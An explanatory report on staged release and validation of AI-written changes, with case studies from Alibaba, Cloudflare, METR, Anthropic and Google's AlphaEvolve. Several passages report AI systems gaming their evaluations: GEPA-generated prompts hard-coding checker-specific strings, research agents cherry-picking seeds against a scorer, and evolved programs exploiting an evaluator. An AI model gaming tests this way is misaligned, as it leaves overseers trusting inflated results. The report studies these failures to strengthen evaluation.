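# Staged deployment of AI-generated changes: matching exposure to the breadth of validation evidence

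## What is changed, how it is released and what counts as evidence

Staged deployment means releasing a change to a running service in steps, so that few people are exposed to the new version while its behaviour is still uncertain. Software companies have long used it for changes that their engineers write. AI systems now write some changes too, including changes to the instructions and code that control the AI systems themselves. An AI-generated change is a modification to a model, prompt, code or routing rule that an AI system proposed or wrote, regardless of who approved it. The version with the change is the candidate, and the version now in service is the incumbent.

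### One change, from proposal to service

Alibaba runs a service in mainland China that answers questions about sports statistics. Its language model follows a system prompt, a set of instructions it receives with every question. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Sports Agent*, describe how an automated process rewrites parts of that prompt. The original prompt let the agent answer from the model's memory without looking anything up, which led to a familiar kind of error. When asked about the basketball player James Harden's 2026 visit to China, the agent replied that no public information was available and then asserted that he had not travelled with his team.

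The process grouped this failure with similar ones and drafted a replacement instruction to search before answering factual questions, support each checkable claim with a search result, and disclose whatever the results do not cover. It tried the edit on an isolated copy of the current version. A separate model audited the wording, then the old and new versions answered the same questions and the process compared their answers pair by pair. On questions not used in the drafting, the mean quality score rose from 65.31 to 71.10, and the process accepted the edit.

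All of this happened offline, and the evidence from live service is weaker. Between June and September 2026, Alibaba upgraded the product to an evolved version that combined prompt changes with a retrained database model. Chen and colleagues compared users in July with users in October and found that seven-day retention had more than doubled. But the two months fall in different parts of the sporting calendar, and Chen and colleagues concede that they cannot attribute the increase to the upgrade alone. A staged release avoids this problem by running the old and new versions during the same weeks.

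Companies differ in how much of this work people do. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* (2026) describes a loop for a digital avatar on the shopping platform TaoLive in which a developer confirms each proposed edit before an AI helps to apply it, and a person chooses between promotion and rollback (returning service to the incumbent). In *A/B Agent* (2026), which concerns recommendation strategies, human experts intercept only system-level risks, and live experiments are used to judge whether a strategy is good.

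### Four kinds of change

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Changing them can alter any of the model's behaviour, including behaviour that nobody meant to change. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gives an example from Anthropic's Claude Haiku models. Haiku 3 preserved every doctest (an example inside a Python file that doubles as a test), Haiku 3.5 removed them all, and Haiku 4.5 preserved them again. A team that upgraded from Haiku 3 to 3.5 would have lost these tests without any visible decline in the code itself.

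Much of what prompts contain is closer to settings than to prose. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), an analysis of system prompts from four community collections, found mostly tool protocols, formatting constraints and similar operational detail. A prompt edit can therefore break a system in the way a settings edit can. *A Taxonomy of Prompt Defects in LLM Systems* (2025) describes a prompt that uses one style of field name while the program reading the output expects another. An edit can also have mixed effects. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), well-meant additions to a prompt moved format compliance, citation and instruction-following in different directions.

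An AI agent's code includes its harness, the program around the model that assembles prompts, calls tools and decides when a task is finished. A fault in the harness can crash the agent, drop part of its history or end its work too early. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, Xu (2026) let models rewrite the harness that was running them, starting from a 49-line version. A new version took over once it passed some engineering checks, chiefly that the edit stayed within a line budget and that the harness could complete a run with a mock model. Such checks catch crashes but do not measure improvement. After five rounds, the harnesses written by GLM-5.3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about five points above the starting version on new tasks, while the one written by the weaker GPT-5.6 Luna scored below it.

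Routing rules decide which model, server, tool or set of instructions handles a request. Requests can go to the wrong destination even when every destination works. A rule can also become outdated without anyone editing it. In Alibaba's service, about 63% of questions needed the database during the playoffs and 43% in the offseason, so rules tuned in one period may work poorly in the other.

The four kinds of change interact. The same prompt can have a different effect on a new model, so *AI Assurance* (2026) treats changing the model and prompt together as the riskiest case and recommends testing the new model with the old prompts first.

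### Why prompts and routing rules can skip the checks

Code usually goes through review, automated tests and a build before release. Prompts and routing rules are often stored as configuration, which a running program reads and an operator can change without building a new version. This lets operators make changes quickly, but it also removes the steps where those changes would have been checked.

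Cloudflare, whose network carries and protects traffic for other companies' websites, had two large outages in late 2025 after releasing configuration changes without staging them. According to Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), new software went first to employees, then to free customers and then to a growing share of everyone else, and an anomaly at any step could trigger an automatic rollback. Configuration changes skipped these steps and reached 90% of servers within seconds. On 18 November, an automatic update to a machine-learning bot detector disrupted traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. On 5 December, a change to a security tool cut off 28% of the applications behind the network for about 25 minutes. By May 2026, Cloudflare was releasing most internal configuration changes gradually, with health monitoring and automatic rollback, much as it did with software.

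Prompt changes can reach users without the required review. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gave responses that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an unauthorized prompt change that had bypassed its code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

Even a careful team may struggle to identify a regression, because a model may respond differently to the same prompt on each run, whereas a conventional test has a fixed right answer. *From Prompting to Engineering* (2026) lists what should count as a regression under those conditions as an open problem. In a small manual trial for *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one for safe encoding the next. The paper suggests that the provider may have silently changed its infrastructure.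 Ordinary randomness could explain a single failure just as well, so one failed test is weaker evidence of a regression in a prompt than in code.

### The stages of release

A candidate goes from proposal to full service in five stages. Its exposure, meaning the number of requests, users and permissions it can affect, grows along the way.

A sandbox is an isolated environment in which the candidate cannot affect users or outside systems. Most offline evaluation (testing on stored or simulated cases) can run there, as Alibaba's paired replay did. Testers can find crashes, wrong answers to known questions and the loss of any skill that the test set includes, and they can safely try hostile inputs, but they cannot find problems that depend on conditions nobody thought to include. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's guidance on running reliable services, adds that artificial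 traffic exercises a lot of code but poorly reproduces accumulated state such as caches and cookies. Some paths are too dangerous to test with artificial traffic. For example, a simulated order on a billing system might charge a real card, so testers leave that path out, which reduces coverage.

In a shadow run, the candidate processes copies of live requests, but its outputs are not used. Google calls this technique traffic teeing. Unlike a sandbox, it tests the candidate on the real wording and mix of requests at real hours. For the sports prompt, a shadow run would show how often the new instruction triggers a search on this week's questions and how many seconds that adds. It would not show how people respond to the candidate, because they see only the incumbent's replies and base their follow-up questions on those. The timing measurements are also unreliable if both versions share a cache,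 because the duplicated requests inflate its hit rate. When an agent can act, the shadow copy must stop before taking the action, or a customer could get two refunds. The run therefore tests which action the agent chooses but not the consequences.

Google defines canarying as a "partial and time-limited deployment" of a change and an evaluation that informs the decision to continue or stop the release. The candidate now answers a small share of real requests, while the incumbent serves the rest over the same period as a control. As rules of thumb, the software-architecture reference arc42 gives 1–5% of traffic as common, and *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* proposes 5–10% for 24 to 48 hours. A canary reveals errors under real conditions and shows how real users react, while limiting the harm a faulty candidate can do. In Google's worked example, a candidate that fails 20% of its requests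 but receives only 5% of the traffic raises the overall error rate to 1%.

A canary does not always confine harm to the small group, though. A canary run at a quiet hour misses faults that appear only under heavy load, and one that runs for two days misses faults that take a week to develop. As arc42 warns, if both versions write to the same database, the canary can corrupt records that the incumbent reads, which spreads the harm beyond the small group.

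Limited production is continuing real service restricted to certain users, tasks, tools or permissions. It may last for months or permanently, and it needs no control group. A canary, which people often confuse with it because both restrict exposure, is a short comparison that ends in a decision to proceed or withdraw. Operators usually choose the boundaries of limited production to contain harm, whereas a canary group should resemble everyone else. In limited production, an agent that edits customer records might only draft changes for a person to approve. This gives slow problems time to appear, such as those that arise from long sessions, returning users or errors accumulating in stored memory. It cannot show how the agent behaves outside the boundary, so six months of read-only work without incident are poor evidence about whether the agent would be safe with permission to write.

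Full deployment sends every eligible request to the candidate. It is the first stage at which the candidate handles the full load and the rarest requests. Because the old version no longer receives requests for live comparison, it is hard to tell whether a drop in quality comes from the change or from outside conditions. Even a largely static system can lose accuracy over time. Before its upgrade, Alibaba's system fell from 88% to 75% in weekly factual accuracy over eight weeks.

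### What counts as evidence, and how broad it is

Validation evidence is everything observed about a candidate that bears on whether it should replace the incumbent, including tests, reviews, simulations and live comparisons. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) formalizes what this evidence must establish. Let V(A, t) be the expected reward of agent A on task t, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let J(A) be the average of V over the tasks users actually bring. Adopting a change c to the current agent A is justified only if J(A with c) > J(A).

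Nobody observes J directly. A test gives scores on a sample of tasks, and how well those scores estimate J depends on how closely the sample matches real use. J is also an average, so it can rise while results for one group of users get much worse. Running a thousand more cases of a familiar kind reduces random error but does not improve the match to real use, because it does not broaden the evidence. The breadth of evidence is the range of conditions under which anyone has observed the candidate, and it has several separate dimensions.

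- Tasks. Over 30 successive versions of Alibaba's prompts and skills, the score on a fixed test set rose from 78.2 to 89.0 but dipped along the way, and Chen and colleagues warn that a repair for one category of failure can hurt another.
- Users. Employees, free customers and paying customers may ask for different things, and evidence from one group transfers to another only so far as they behave alike.
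- Session length. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces one fault in its coding agent to sessions that had been idle for over an hour, a condition that short test conversations never reach.
- Load. Performance defects typically appear only when traffic is heavy.
- Tools and side effects. A candidate may have produced good text in every test and never have sent an email or changed a record. Rollback does not undo such effects. They need a compensating action, a separate step that repairs the damage, and some of them have none.
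- Duration. In six months Alibaba's service gained three data sources and saw changes to more than 100 data fields, so a test result there has a limited shelf life.
- Combination with other changes. Edits that help individually can conflict, which is why Alibaba's process replays accepted edits together before it adopts them.

A candidate can have strong evidence on one dimension and none on another. The sports prompt gained 5.79 points on held-out questions, which is decent evidence about tasks, but replaying stored questions provides little information about peak load or how users react to an agent that more often admits what it could not find. The practical question is therefore how much exposure the tests' coverage justifies.

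The public record does not show that an AI system proposed the changes behind several of the best-documented failures, including those of OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025 and of Claude Code in spring 2026. These failures are still relevant, because a prompt line or routing rule can pass its tests and then fail in the same way whoever wrote it. AI authorship does add a difficulty. Lonkar (2026) points out in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that an automated proposer can draw on earlier test results when it drafts the next candidate, and that a candidate can alter the prompts or output formats that later evidence depends on.

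## Why passing a narrow test does not show general improvement

A test score is an estimate of J, the average reward over the tasks users bring. A candidate can beat the incumbent on a test without having a higher J, for several unrelated reasons. They need different remedies, and a larger test addresses only some of them.

### Picking the best of many candidates

An automated proposer can write dozens of candidates in an afternoon, and the obvious next step is to test them all and keep the winner. Suppose there are 40 candidates and none is better than the incumbent: each would succeed on exactly 70% of users' tasks. A team scores each candidate independently on 200 tasks. Chance spreads the scores around 70% with a standard error of

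√(0.70 × 0.30 / 200) ≈ 0.032, or about 3.2 percentage points.

The highest of 40 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.16 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 77% without any real improvement.

A routine significance check does not help if the team ignores the other 39 candidates it tried. The usual 95% interval around the winner's 77% runs from about 71% to 83%, which excludes the true value of 70%. If each useless candidate has a 5% chance of looking significantly better than 70%, the chance that at least one of the 40 will is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by 40, which brings the overall risk back to about 5%. A candidate must then score about 80%, instead of about 75%, to count as an improvement.

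The example is a worst case. If all 40 candidates answer the same 200 tasks, their scores tend to rise and fall together, which shrinks the winner's excess. With a correlation of 0.5 between scores, the excess is about 5 points instead of 7. Real candidates also differ in quality. If their true success rates vary by about as much as the standard error, roughly half of the winner's lead over the average candidate reflects a real difference in quality. Choosing the top scorer is therefore sensible, but quoting its winning score as an estimate of how it will perform is a mistake. A fresh set of tasks, used once and only on the winner, gives an unbiased estimate, which in the example would average 70%.

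Selecting the best result can also mislead a team about how good the proposer is. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that make lasting changes to themselves, notes that more attempts improve the best result even when the average attempt is no better. It cites work in which evolving agent programs lost their advantage over simple search once both had comparable budgets. It also describes a benchmark that rescores the unchanged agent with matching random seeds, which shows how large a "gain" noise alone can produce.

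### No failures in 300 runs

A single candidate with a perfect test record can still fail. If the true failure rate is p and the runs are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%, which is approximately 3/n (the rule of three). After 300 clean runs, the upper bound is about 1%, so a service with a million requests a day could still have 10,000 failures daily. Lowering the bound to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs.

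The independence assumption is easy to break. Running each of 30 tasks ten times gives 300 runs, but a model that solves a task once will often solve it every time. If all ten runs of each task give the same result, the test contains only 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%.

The runs must also resemble real requests. If a candidate fails only on 30% of the requests from a group that makes up 1% of traffic, its overall failure rate is 0.3%, and a random sample of 300 requests has about a 41% chance of containing no failures. Some faults will not appear in any number of ordinary test runs, such as the Claude Code fault that occurred only after a session had sat idle for over an hour.

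### Testing repeatedly on the same tasks

The selection example assumed that someone wrote all 40 candidates before seeing any scores. An automated improver usually works in a loop in which each score influences the next candidate. Information about the test then leaks into the candidates, even if the improver has no access to an answer key.

As an extreme case, suppose a participant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 200 yes-or-no questions and can resubmit answers. The participant guesses every answer and notes the score, then changes one answer and submits again. If the score rises, the new answer is right, and if it falls, the old one was. Repeating this for each question gives a perfect score after about 200 submissions, but the participant would still get only about half of any new questions right.

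The same process can be visible in the output of automated optimizers. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) examines a prompt that GEPA produced for a benchmark of command-line tasks. GEPA rewrites prompts after reviewing an agent's attempts, and this one grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195. Some of the new text was a general checklist. Other parts named individual tasks and listed the exact folder path and web status code that the checking program required, or the exact phrases it searched for in the output. These lines can raise the score on those tasks, but they are of little use to someone setting up a different web server.

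Limiting the number of submissions may do little to stop an improver from exploiting a test. In an Anthropic experiment, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*) gave a team of AI research agents unlimited access to a remote scorer. The agents found ways to exploit it, including rerunning methods with different random seeds and picking the good results. A cap suppressed this behaviour only when it was very strict, at around 10 submissions over hundreds of hours. Under looser caps, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still used the same exploits. It is safer to keep a final set of tasks that the improver can never query, and to retire that set once its results have influenced further changes.

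### Graders that accept wrong answers

A grader may be a program, a person or another model, and any of them can accept wrong answers. These errors matter most when a candidate changes how often they occur. Suppose a system succeeds on 70% of tasks, and the grader accepts every correct answer plus 20% of the wrong ones. The score is 70 + 0.2 × 30 = 76%. If a candidate makes the wrong answers more persuasive and the grader accepts 40% of them, the score rises to 82% even though the system solves no more tasks than before. Testing on more cases would only make the team more confident in the inflated score. Some evidence gates, which are the rules that decide whether a candidate may proceed, correct for a grader's measured errors.

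METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, measured a gap of this kind in coding. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified gives AI agents real problems from open-source projects and checks their patches with automated tests. METR asked four maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 AI-written patches and 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers reviewed them as they would in real life, without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote each patch. They accepted only 68% of the human patches. Because human reviewers are inconsistent, METR reported the AI results as a percentage of that baseline.

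Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 points below the automated pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some only had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the reported problem.

The study supports the conclusion that a patch that passes the tests on this benchmark may still be one that the project would refuse. It does not show that agents cannot write acceptable patches, because they had one attempt each and no chance to respond to feedback, which human developers normally get. The maintainers also worked without the projects' usual automated checks. The newest model in the sample was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the gap may differ for later models.

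An AI system that writes or runs its own checks adds another source of error. Pu and colleagues cite a study in which model-generated code reviews became more favourable while the code got worse, and another in which self-written tests rewarded behaviour that failed in deployment. A grader that becomes more lenient between two test runs can also make a candidate appear to improve when it hasn't changed. Teams can detect this by rescoring the incumbent with the current grader.

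### Tasks unlike those in service

The Anthropic experiment also tested how well its agents' discoveries worked elsewhere. The research problem was to train a strong model using only the labels of a weaker one. The score, called the performance gap recovered, was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it matched a version trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Wen and colleagues calculated both scores on held-out data about which of two chat replies people prefer.

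The researchers then tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to numerical settings. The highest-scoring method improved results in both fields. The other worked in mathematics but failed in coding, where the strong model's untrained guesses, which the method relied on, were much weaker.

The results at production scale were weaker still. The researchers adapted one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78 in the original setting, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The best configuration improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the 0.78 one, so we do not know from this trial how the 0.97 method would have done. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw a strong enough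 signal from the larger model, and they left several ways of doing so untried. The method failed to transfer under one set of conditions, which does not prove that it cannot work at that scale.

More encouragingly, a later study found that success on a narrow test can transfer well. Anthropic had Claude develop training methods for ten kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as deception and flattery, then tested them on benchmarks withheld during development. The best methods worked on these benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, one method closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. Scores on the original benchmarks could not have shown that the methods would transfer without the tests on withheld benchmarks and larger models.

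### Changes that alter the conditions of the test

Even tasks copied exactly from today's service may not represent tomorrow's, because deploying the candidate can change the service. For example, a routing rule that sends requests to the fastest server may pick the right one in a small test, but when every request goes there, the load makes that server the slowest.

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, study this problem under the name improvement fidelity. Let π be the incumbent's policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, and π′ the candidate's. Let M[π] be the world that results from putting π into service, including everyone's reactions to it. A proxy test estimates the improvement as

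Δ_V = J_V(π′) − J_V(π),

where J_V is the score on the proxy. The improvement in deployment is

Δ* = J(π′; M[π′]) − J(π; M[π]).

The second formula compares the policies, each in the world it creates. Improvement fidelity concerns whether the two quantities have the same sign and give the same ranking for the changes an improver actually proposes.

The restriction to proposed changes matters because a proxy can be very accurate overall and still fail on them. Suppose a proxy scores 100 policies with evenly spaced true values perfectly, except that it swaps the scores of two neighbours. The rank correlation between proxy and truth is above 0.9999. But if the improver always proposes moving from the better neighbour to the worse one, the proxy scores a harmful change as an improvement every time. A stronger guarantee requires the proxy to be accurate for every policy. If its score for a policy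 is never wrong by more than ε, its estimate of an improvement is wrong by at most 2ε, so it will score any true gain larger than 2ε as a gain.

In simulated experiments, Wang and colleagues examined 90 decisions in two small poker games and a set of social games. Each decision was a choice between keeping the incumbent and switching to one of several candidates. In 51 of the 90, none of the options that were best on the proxy were among the best in deployment. In a separate test with Leduc poker, a simplified two-player game, changes that looked good on the proxy turned out to be harmful 2.5% of the time when opponents adapted for one step and 51.7% of the time when they adapted for eight.

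These numbers should not be applied to chatbots or coding agents, because the experiments ran entirely in simulation and included opponents that adapt by design. The correct answer to a sports question, by contrast, does not change when the prompt changes. The risk is more serious where other people or systems respond to the candidate, as in pricing, recommendation, fraud detection and load balancing. A small canary may also miss this risk, because a candidate with 1% of the traffic has little effect on the people and systems around it.

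When only a few realistic tests are possible, Wang and colleagues also propose running them on the candidates whose results are most likely to change the final choice. In a driving simulator with eight candidates and four realistic tests, the average loss from choosing wrongly was 0.0055 with this method, compared with 0.0435 when the tests were spread evenly. The main comparison in the social games was inconclusive, so the benefit depends on whether a few tests can separate the leading candidates.

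### Losses in abilities nobody measured

In its study of the ten undesirable behaviours, Anthropic rejected any method that damaged a fixed set of general capabilities. It acknowledges that the accepted methods may have damaged capabilities it did not measure. A prompt edit poses the same problem on a smaller scale, since a single instruction can affect every task the system performs.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* shows this with two small models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on three tasks with 30 test cases each. In extraction, the model had to pull information from a text and return it in a strict data format. In source-based answering, it had to answer from supplied documents and cite them. The third task tested whether it followed instructions, such as those about length and format. The table gives the number of cases passed with a minimal baseline prompt, with generic rules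 added to the user's prompt, and with a full "improved" system prompt.

| Model and task | Baseline | Generic rules | Full prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen, extraction | 4 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen, source-based answering | 26 | 9 | 16 |
| Qwen, instruction-following | 20 | 17 | 19 |
| **Qwen, total of 90** | **50** | **48** | **65** |
| Llama, extraction | 0 | 2 | 28 |
| Llama, source-based answering | 19 | 22 | 16 |
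| Llama, instruction-following | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| **Llama, total of 90** | **39** | **44** | **68** |

A team that tested the full prompt with Qwen on extraction alone would have seen the score rise from 4 to a perfect 30. A team that ran all three tests but looked only at the total would have seen it rise from 50 to 65. Both would have missed the drop in source-based answering from 26 to 16. The generic rules cut Qwen's score on that task to 9 but slightly raised Llama's, so a team could not have used one model's result to predict the other's.

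The baseline was easy to beat on extraction because it often put explanations or formatting marks around the data, which broke the strict format. The source-based test checked for citation marks and expected words, so it did not establish whether the answers were faithful to the documents. With one run per case, small differences such as Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be chance, but Qwen's fall from 26 to 9 is too large for that.

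Code tests have similar blind spots. Pu and colleagues point to TeSearch, a method for generating small but demanding test suites. In *Small but Mighty*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried it on an agent that edits its own harness. They had GPT-5.4 revise eight parts of mini-swe-agent, an open-source coding agent. Some revisions were supposed to preserve the code's behaviour, for example while making it faster, and others changed the behaviour in ways that could be mistaken for such improvements. Two people checked the revisions, which left 217 that changed behaviour and 253 that preserved it.

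The repository's own tests rejected 25.3% of the behaviour-changing revisions, compared with 59.9% for the generated suites. The generated suites also rejected 10 of the 253 harmless revisions. The difference was largest in code that reads the model's output or prepares its input. In the part that interprets text commands, the repository tests caught 4% of the changes and the generated suites caught 56%. Cheng and colleagues explain that ordinary tests check whether a component does its job. TeSearch plants small faults in the code and favours suites that detect them, so its tests also cover details such as default values and error types.

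Of the 415 revisions in the experiment that passed the repository tests, 162 (39%) had changed behaviour. The generated suites still passed 87 revisions with changed behaviour. Such changes are not always harmful, and the researchers had produced many of them on purpose.

### Changes that interact

Testing every change separately would not reveal conflicts between changes. Ten accepted edits form 45 pairs and more than 1,000 possible combinations. Few teams will test every combination, and an AI system can propose edits much faster than people can examine how they fit together.

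*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports how edits interfered when an agent was given different kinds of work over time. The researchers kept the weights of Gemini 3.6 Flash fixed while three automated methods changed the prompts, stored memories or code around the model. Tasks arrived in blocks of 50, and after each block the researchers tested the agent on every kind of task, including kinds it had not yet been given.

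In one sequence, the agent handled two blocks of database questions before any requests that required calling software tools. By the end of those blocks, GEPA had added database-exploration instructions to the shared prompt, and accuracy on tool requests with missing information had fallen by 6.8 points. The instructions encouraged the agent to look things up when it should have asked the user for the missing information.

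Later edits also erased earlier gains. When the tool requests arrived, GEPA compressed seven sections of database advice from 3,386 characters to 1,034, and a 4-point gain on one database disappeared by the end of the sequence. The average over all four kinds of task was still 5.8 points above the starting level. When the researchers mixed the four kinds instead of presenting them in blocks, GEPA's final gain was only 0.9 points, so mixing did not remove the conflict.

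The clearest conflict arose between two kinds of tool request that look almost identical. The agent should ask a question when a request omits necessary information, but not when the request is complete. Under Meta-Harness, a method that accepts an edit only if it improves a validation score on the current tasks, the agent learned to ask for missing information in 60.8% of the cases where it should. In the next block, the validation test contained only complete requests, and Meta-Harness accepted an edit telling the agent to use its tools immediately. The rate of asking then fell to 8.5%, and accuracy on incomplete requests dropped by about 10 points.

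Limiting where an edit applies can reduce such conflicts. ReasoningBank stores lessons separately and retrieves the one most similar to the current request. It lost an average of 1.9 points on other tasks, compared with 4.3 for GEPA, but gained only about half as much on the tasks it was learning. Retrieval by similarity also worked poorly when requests looked alike but needed opposite treatment. At the end, ReasoningBank retrieved a lesson from the complete requests for 52% of the incomplete ones.

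### What a narrow pass supports

Passing a test supports a claim about the tasks, conditions and grader in that test. For Alibaba's sports prompt, the claim would be that the new instruction raised the quality score on held-out stored questions, with that test's model and scoring method. The claim should also include how many candidates the process tried and whether earlier results on those questions influenced the edit, since the same score is weaker evidence after 40 attempts than after one. Extending the claim to long conversations or another model requires evidence from those conditions.

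A narrow test can still be useful without proving general improvement, because it can filter out bad candidates quickly and with little compute, leaving fewer for slower, more realistic tests. When METR's maintainers reviewed patches that had failed the automated tests, they found a valid patch for only 1 of 27 problems. On that benchmark, a failure was much more informative than a pass. TeSearch's suites took 3.5 seconds per decision and required no model calls, so an agent could run them on every revision it proposed.

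Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed revisions silently change behaviour. A suite with TeSearch's error rates would remove about 60 of them and wrongly discard about 36 of the 900 harmless revisions, which is a worthwhile result for an hour of computing. Running the same suite again would not catch the remaining 40 or so, because they have already passed every test in it.

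## Automated search for improvements: Google's cluster scheduler and a search ranking system

Google and an online travel platform have each described an AI system that generated a change to a live service. Google's system wrote a rule for assigning work to machines in the company's data centres, and Google later measured the saving across its fleet. The travel platform's system redesigned the model that ranks search results, and the published evidence for that change is an offline score.

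### A rule for placing jobs

Google's data centres run a cluster manager called Borg, which assigns each computing job to a machine. Poor assignments leave resources unusable. For example, a machine that has run out of memory cannot accept another job, even if half of its processing capacity is idle. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how an AI system of the same name wrote a new rule for making these assignments.

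For each waiting job, Borg finds the machines that are available and able to run it. The rule scores those machines, and Borg picks the one with the highest score, taking some other objectives into account. Let c be the CPU capacity the job needs divided by the machine's free CPU capacity, and let m be the same ratio for memory. The rule is

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

The first two terms favour machines with more free CPU and memory. The last two add up to 2 when the job would take the same share of each, and to more than 2 when the shares differ. Suppose a job needs 4 CPUs and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 CPUs and 32 GB free scores −3, because the job would take half of each. A machine with 5 CPUs and 64 GB free scores about −4.6, so Borg would choose the first machine. On the second, the job would leave 48 GB of memory free but only one CPU to use it.

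### How AlphaEvolve writes and selects programs

Engineers give AlphaEvolve a starting program, mark the parts it may change and write an evaluation function that scores each result. For the scheduler, the starting program was the rule already in service. AlphaEvolve then repeats four steps:

1. It takes an earlier program from a database as the parent and puts it in a prompt, along with other programs and their scores.
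2. Gemini models propose edits to the parent, usually as blocks of code to find and replace.
3. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it.
4. The program and its scores go into the database, where later prompts can draw on them.

The database also preserves variety among the programs, because always continuing from the top scorer could trap the search in small variations on one idea. The evaluation can start with small, easy tests so that faulty candidates fail before they use much computing time. AlphaEvolve needs only thousands of language model samples, whereas its predecessor FunSearch used millions, so it can spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating any one candidate. Google used an early version of AlphaEvolve for the scheduler, so some of these details may have been different then.

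AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluation function, but its candidates can still exploit weaknesses in it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians working with AlphaEvolve, describes programs that earned undeserved high scores by returning an unexpected type of data. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026), which applies AlphaEvolve to a problem in geometry, warns that the system optimizes whatever the evaluation code measures. Trust in a scheduling rule is therefore limited by the reliability of the simulator that scores it.

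### From the simulator to the fleet

Google scored candidate rules in a simulator of its data centres, using historical snapshots of workloads and capacity from across the fleet. It then tested the new rule on recent workloads and capacity that the search had not used. A rule that had merely adapted to quirks of the old snapshots would probably have lost its advantage on this newer data. The test could not reveal errors in the simulator, because they would affect both sets of results.

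The new rule outperformed the existing one on the unseen data, and Google deployed it across the entire fleet. Novikov and colleagues report that measurements after deployment confirmed the simulator's results. On average, the rule recovers 0.7% of the fleet's computing resources, which would otherwise be stranded. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the paper, the rule had already been in production for over a year.

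Such a check in live service is unusual. *Large Language Models for AI Infrastructure* (2026), a survey of AI-written improvements to computing systems, finds that among several scheduling studies, only the AlphaEvolve study reports production deployment. It also warns that evolved rules can overfit the evaluator.

Google chose AlphaEvolve over deep reinforcement learning, which would have trained a neural network to make the decisions. Novikov and colleagues report that the written rule performed better and was easier to interpret, debug, predict and deploy. The function is a few lines long, so an engineer can work out its score for any machine by hand. The engineer can also read it to find cases that a replay might not include. For example, the term m/c divides by zero if a job requests no CPU, so the engineer can check whether Borg ever passes such a job to the rule. Finding the inputs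 that cause trouble for a neural network would take much more testing.

The rule's limited role also limits the harm it can do. Borg has already excluded unsuitable machines, so even a bad score cannot send a job to a machine that can't run it. Novikov and colleagues therefore call the scheduling decisions "effectively correct by construction". The decisions are not guaranteed to be efficient, since a bad rule could still strand more resources than the old one.

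Other changes AlphaEvolve proposed needed different checks, depending on what they could break. One rule divides large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces during Gemini's training. It affects speed but does not change the mathematical operation, so Google searched for the rule using half of a collection of realistic input sizes and tested it on the other half. The rule made the operation 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Another change rewrote low-level code for a model's attention mechanism and could have altered its results. Google compared each version with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for every possible input. A third change removed unnecessary bits from a chip circuit, and the chip's designers checked that it still worked correctly. Thorough checking before release matters most for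 the circuit, because rollback cannot repair a chip after it is made.

### What Google has not published about the rollout

Google's accounts of AlphaEvolve do not describe the stages between the simulator and the whole fleet, such as how many clusters received the rule first, how long each stage lasted, or what result would have triggered a rollback. Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025), in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*, repeat the 0.7% figure without adding these details. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update published a year after the announcement, describes new uses of the system but gives no new measurement for the scheduler.

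Google has published more about another change to Borg. Worah and Maas (2025) describe NILAS in *Solving virtual machine puzzles*. The algorithm predicts how long virtual machines will run and groups those likely to finish at similar times. They report production pilots followed by fleet-wide rollouts, which increased the share of empty host machines by 2.3 to 9.2 percentage points. The prediction model is part of Borg's code, so it went through the same testing and rollout process as any other code change to the scheduler. AlphaEvolve's rule is also scheduler code and probably went through that process, but Google has not confirmed this.

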